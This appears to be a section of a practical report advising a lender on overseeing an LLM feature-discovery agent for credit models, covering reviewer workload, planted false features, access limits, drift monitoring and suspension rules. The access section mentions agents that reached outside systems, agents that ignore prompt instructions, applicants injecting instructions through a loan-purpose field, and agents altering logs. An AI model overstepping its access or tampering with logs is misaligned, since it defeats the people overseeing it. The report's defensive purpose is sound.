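Reviewed adoption depends on people catching false features, and they may catch fewer when they have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

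| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled after ten months. The increase followed each developer's use of AI and had little to do with the date of the announcement, so a lender could see a similar rise without setting a target. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment.

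The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that many defects don't lead to reversals. They did not measure what share of errors the reviewers caught, so the lender can't get that figure from this study.

A feature-discovery agent can also produce proposals faster than people can check them. The reassuring result on quality applies much less well to feature discovery. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that software is unusually easy to verify because programs can test it and errors surface quickly. A false feature may go unnoticed until loans default a year later, whereas a broken payment page brings complaints within an hour.

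Reviewers may also understand less of what they approve. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew. They also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' ability to understand, read and debug code.

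As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues don't test whether this improves oversight, but a lender could try it with little effort. Once a quarter, an auditor could pick an adopted feature and ask whoever approved it to explain what the code computes and when each input becomes known.

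The approval should also limit each reviewer to the number of proposals per week that they handled in the trial. Any extra proposals should wait, because the profit from reviewed adoption in the trial was so small that a fall in the catch rate would eliminate it.

### Expert preferences are not a safety check

Experts can also help an agent choose which features to try. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM proposes 15 features per round and a statistical model estimates how much each would help. The system asks an expert to compare two features only when the answer could change its choice and the possible benefit justifies the interruption.

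When GPT-4o proposed features for XGBoost, adding these preferences raised AUC by an average of about 0.003 across 13 datasets, calculated from the published results. AUC fell slightly on the two medical datasets, on diabetes and heart disease. The "expert" in this test was also GPT-4o, using a ranking of the most important columns, so the gain is only weak evidence of what a human expert would add.

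A second test involved 31 people with a background in machine learning. Those who answered the system's questions got better features than those who directed the LLM themselves, and they finished sooner and with less mental effort. Every group included a person, so the test can't show whether a person adds anything. Neither test measured whether experts reject false features. The lender could use such comparisons to save its experts' time, but not to replace their review.

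### Hide false features among the real ones

The reviewers caught 92 percent of the hidden false features in the trial, but they may become less careful once it is over. The lender can check by mixing 20 new false features into the real proposals each quarter. These should have the same kinds of fault as those in the trial, and some should be proxies. The reviewers should know that some proposals are false, but not which ones. Someone outside the team keeps a list of these false features, and the software that updates the default model blocks everything on it, so any that the reviewers miss do no harm.

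If the reviewers miss four or more of the 20, the lender suspends reviewed adoption. The table shows how often this would happen.

| True catch rate | Chance of missing at least four of 20 |
|---|---|
| 92% | 7% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 70% | 89% |

A single batch will often miss a decline to 80 percent, so the lender should also add up the results over the year. At $2,000 per review, a batch costs $40,000, less than half the cost of one false feature. A reviewer could pass by rejecting everything, so the lender should also hide a few sound features and count how many the reviewer accepts.

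### What the agent may access

A feature-discovery agent needs little access to do its work.

| The agent needs | The agent must not have |
|---|---|
| A read-only copy of the training and validation loans, without names | The live loan database, the sealed loans, or the lists of planted signals and false features |
| An isolated environment in which to run code | Write access to production systems, including the default model |
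| A connection to the LLM, if the supplier hosts it | Any other internet connection |
| A tool that scores its features | Permission to change that tool or the logs |

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which agents being tested had reached outside systems. The lender should therefore enforce these limits with file permissions and network controls, because an agent can disregard an instruction in its prompt. The lender should also monitor the connection to a hosted LLM, since it sends borrowers' data to another company. An applicant could type instructions to the model into the loan-purpose box, and restricting the agent's access reduces the damage those instructions could do.

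The logs need protection because the lender will rely on them if something goes wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. The lender should copy the provenance records to storage that the agent can't reach.

### Monitor the features in use

Once a feature is in the default model, the lender should monitor its values, its contribution to accuracy, and its effect on different groups of applicants. This includes features that analysts adopted from the agent's suggestions.

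Credit analysts often measure drift in values with the population stability index. They divide the feature's values into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band when the lender built the model (e) with the share now (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

Suppose the lender sorts applicants by debt divided by income.

| Band | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
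| Below 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Above 0.4 | 30% | 50% | 0.10 |

The total is 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, so 0.19 needs an explanation. Applicants may really have more debt, in which case the feature is working as intended. Or a new application form may be recording monthly income where the old one recorded annual income.

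To check whether the feature still improves predictions, the lender trains the default model with and without it and compares the two on each new group of loans that has had time to default. Missed payments in the first three months can give an earlier warning. A good feature can also seem to become less useful if the lender refuses most applicants with a bad value, because the lender no longer sees how they would have repaid. Approving a small random share of borderline applicants whom the model would refuse preserves some of this evidence.

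Complaints and reversed decisions can reveal harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the feature appears as a reason in 2,000 refusal letters. On appeal, loan officers reverse 18 of 200 refusals (9 percent) for applicants aged 62 or over and 54 of 1,800 (3 percent) for younger applicants. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance. The feature may describe older applicants badly, even if it works well on average. Since many people never appeal, loan officers should also re-examine a random sample of refusals from each group.

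### Suspension, ownership and a fallback

The lender should agree the triggers for suspension before the first feature goes into use.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A leaked column, or code that doesn't match its name | Suspend the feature the same day and check everything else from that search |
| A PSI above 0.25 that nobody can explain within two weeks | Suspend the feature |
| No gain in accuracy in two successive quarterly groups of loans | Remove the feature at the next rebuild |
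| A reversal rate in one group at least twice that of others, beyond what chance explains | Suspend the feature while loan officers investigate |
| Reviewers miss four or more of 20 hidden false features | Stop reviewed adoption |
| The agent reaches a forbidden system or changes a log | Switch off the agent and examine all its recent work |

One named person should own these decisions, with a deputy for absences. The Federal Reserve recommends specifying which people are responsible for each activity, including monitoring, and watching for conflicts of interest. The owner should be able to suspend a feature without asking the team that benefits from it, but someone else should decide when to restore it. The owner should also watch for new rules, because the OCC said in April 2026 that US bank regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

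A suspension is practical only if the lender has another model to use. Deleting a column from a trained model can make its predictions unreliable, so the lender should keep a second model for predicting default that uses none of the agent's features. It should retrain and validate this fallback at every rebuild, prepare the matching reasons for refusal letters, and practise the switch once a year. If the lender uses an LLM to label text, the fallback also protects the lender when the supplier withdraws the LLM at short notice.

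Switching models protects only future applicants. If a suspended feature turns out to be faulty, the lender should also use the fallback to rescore the people it refused while the feature was in use, and invite those who pass to reapply. It can do this with the records it keeps under Regulation B.
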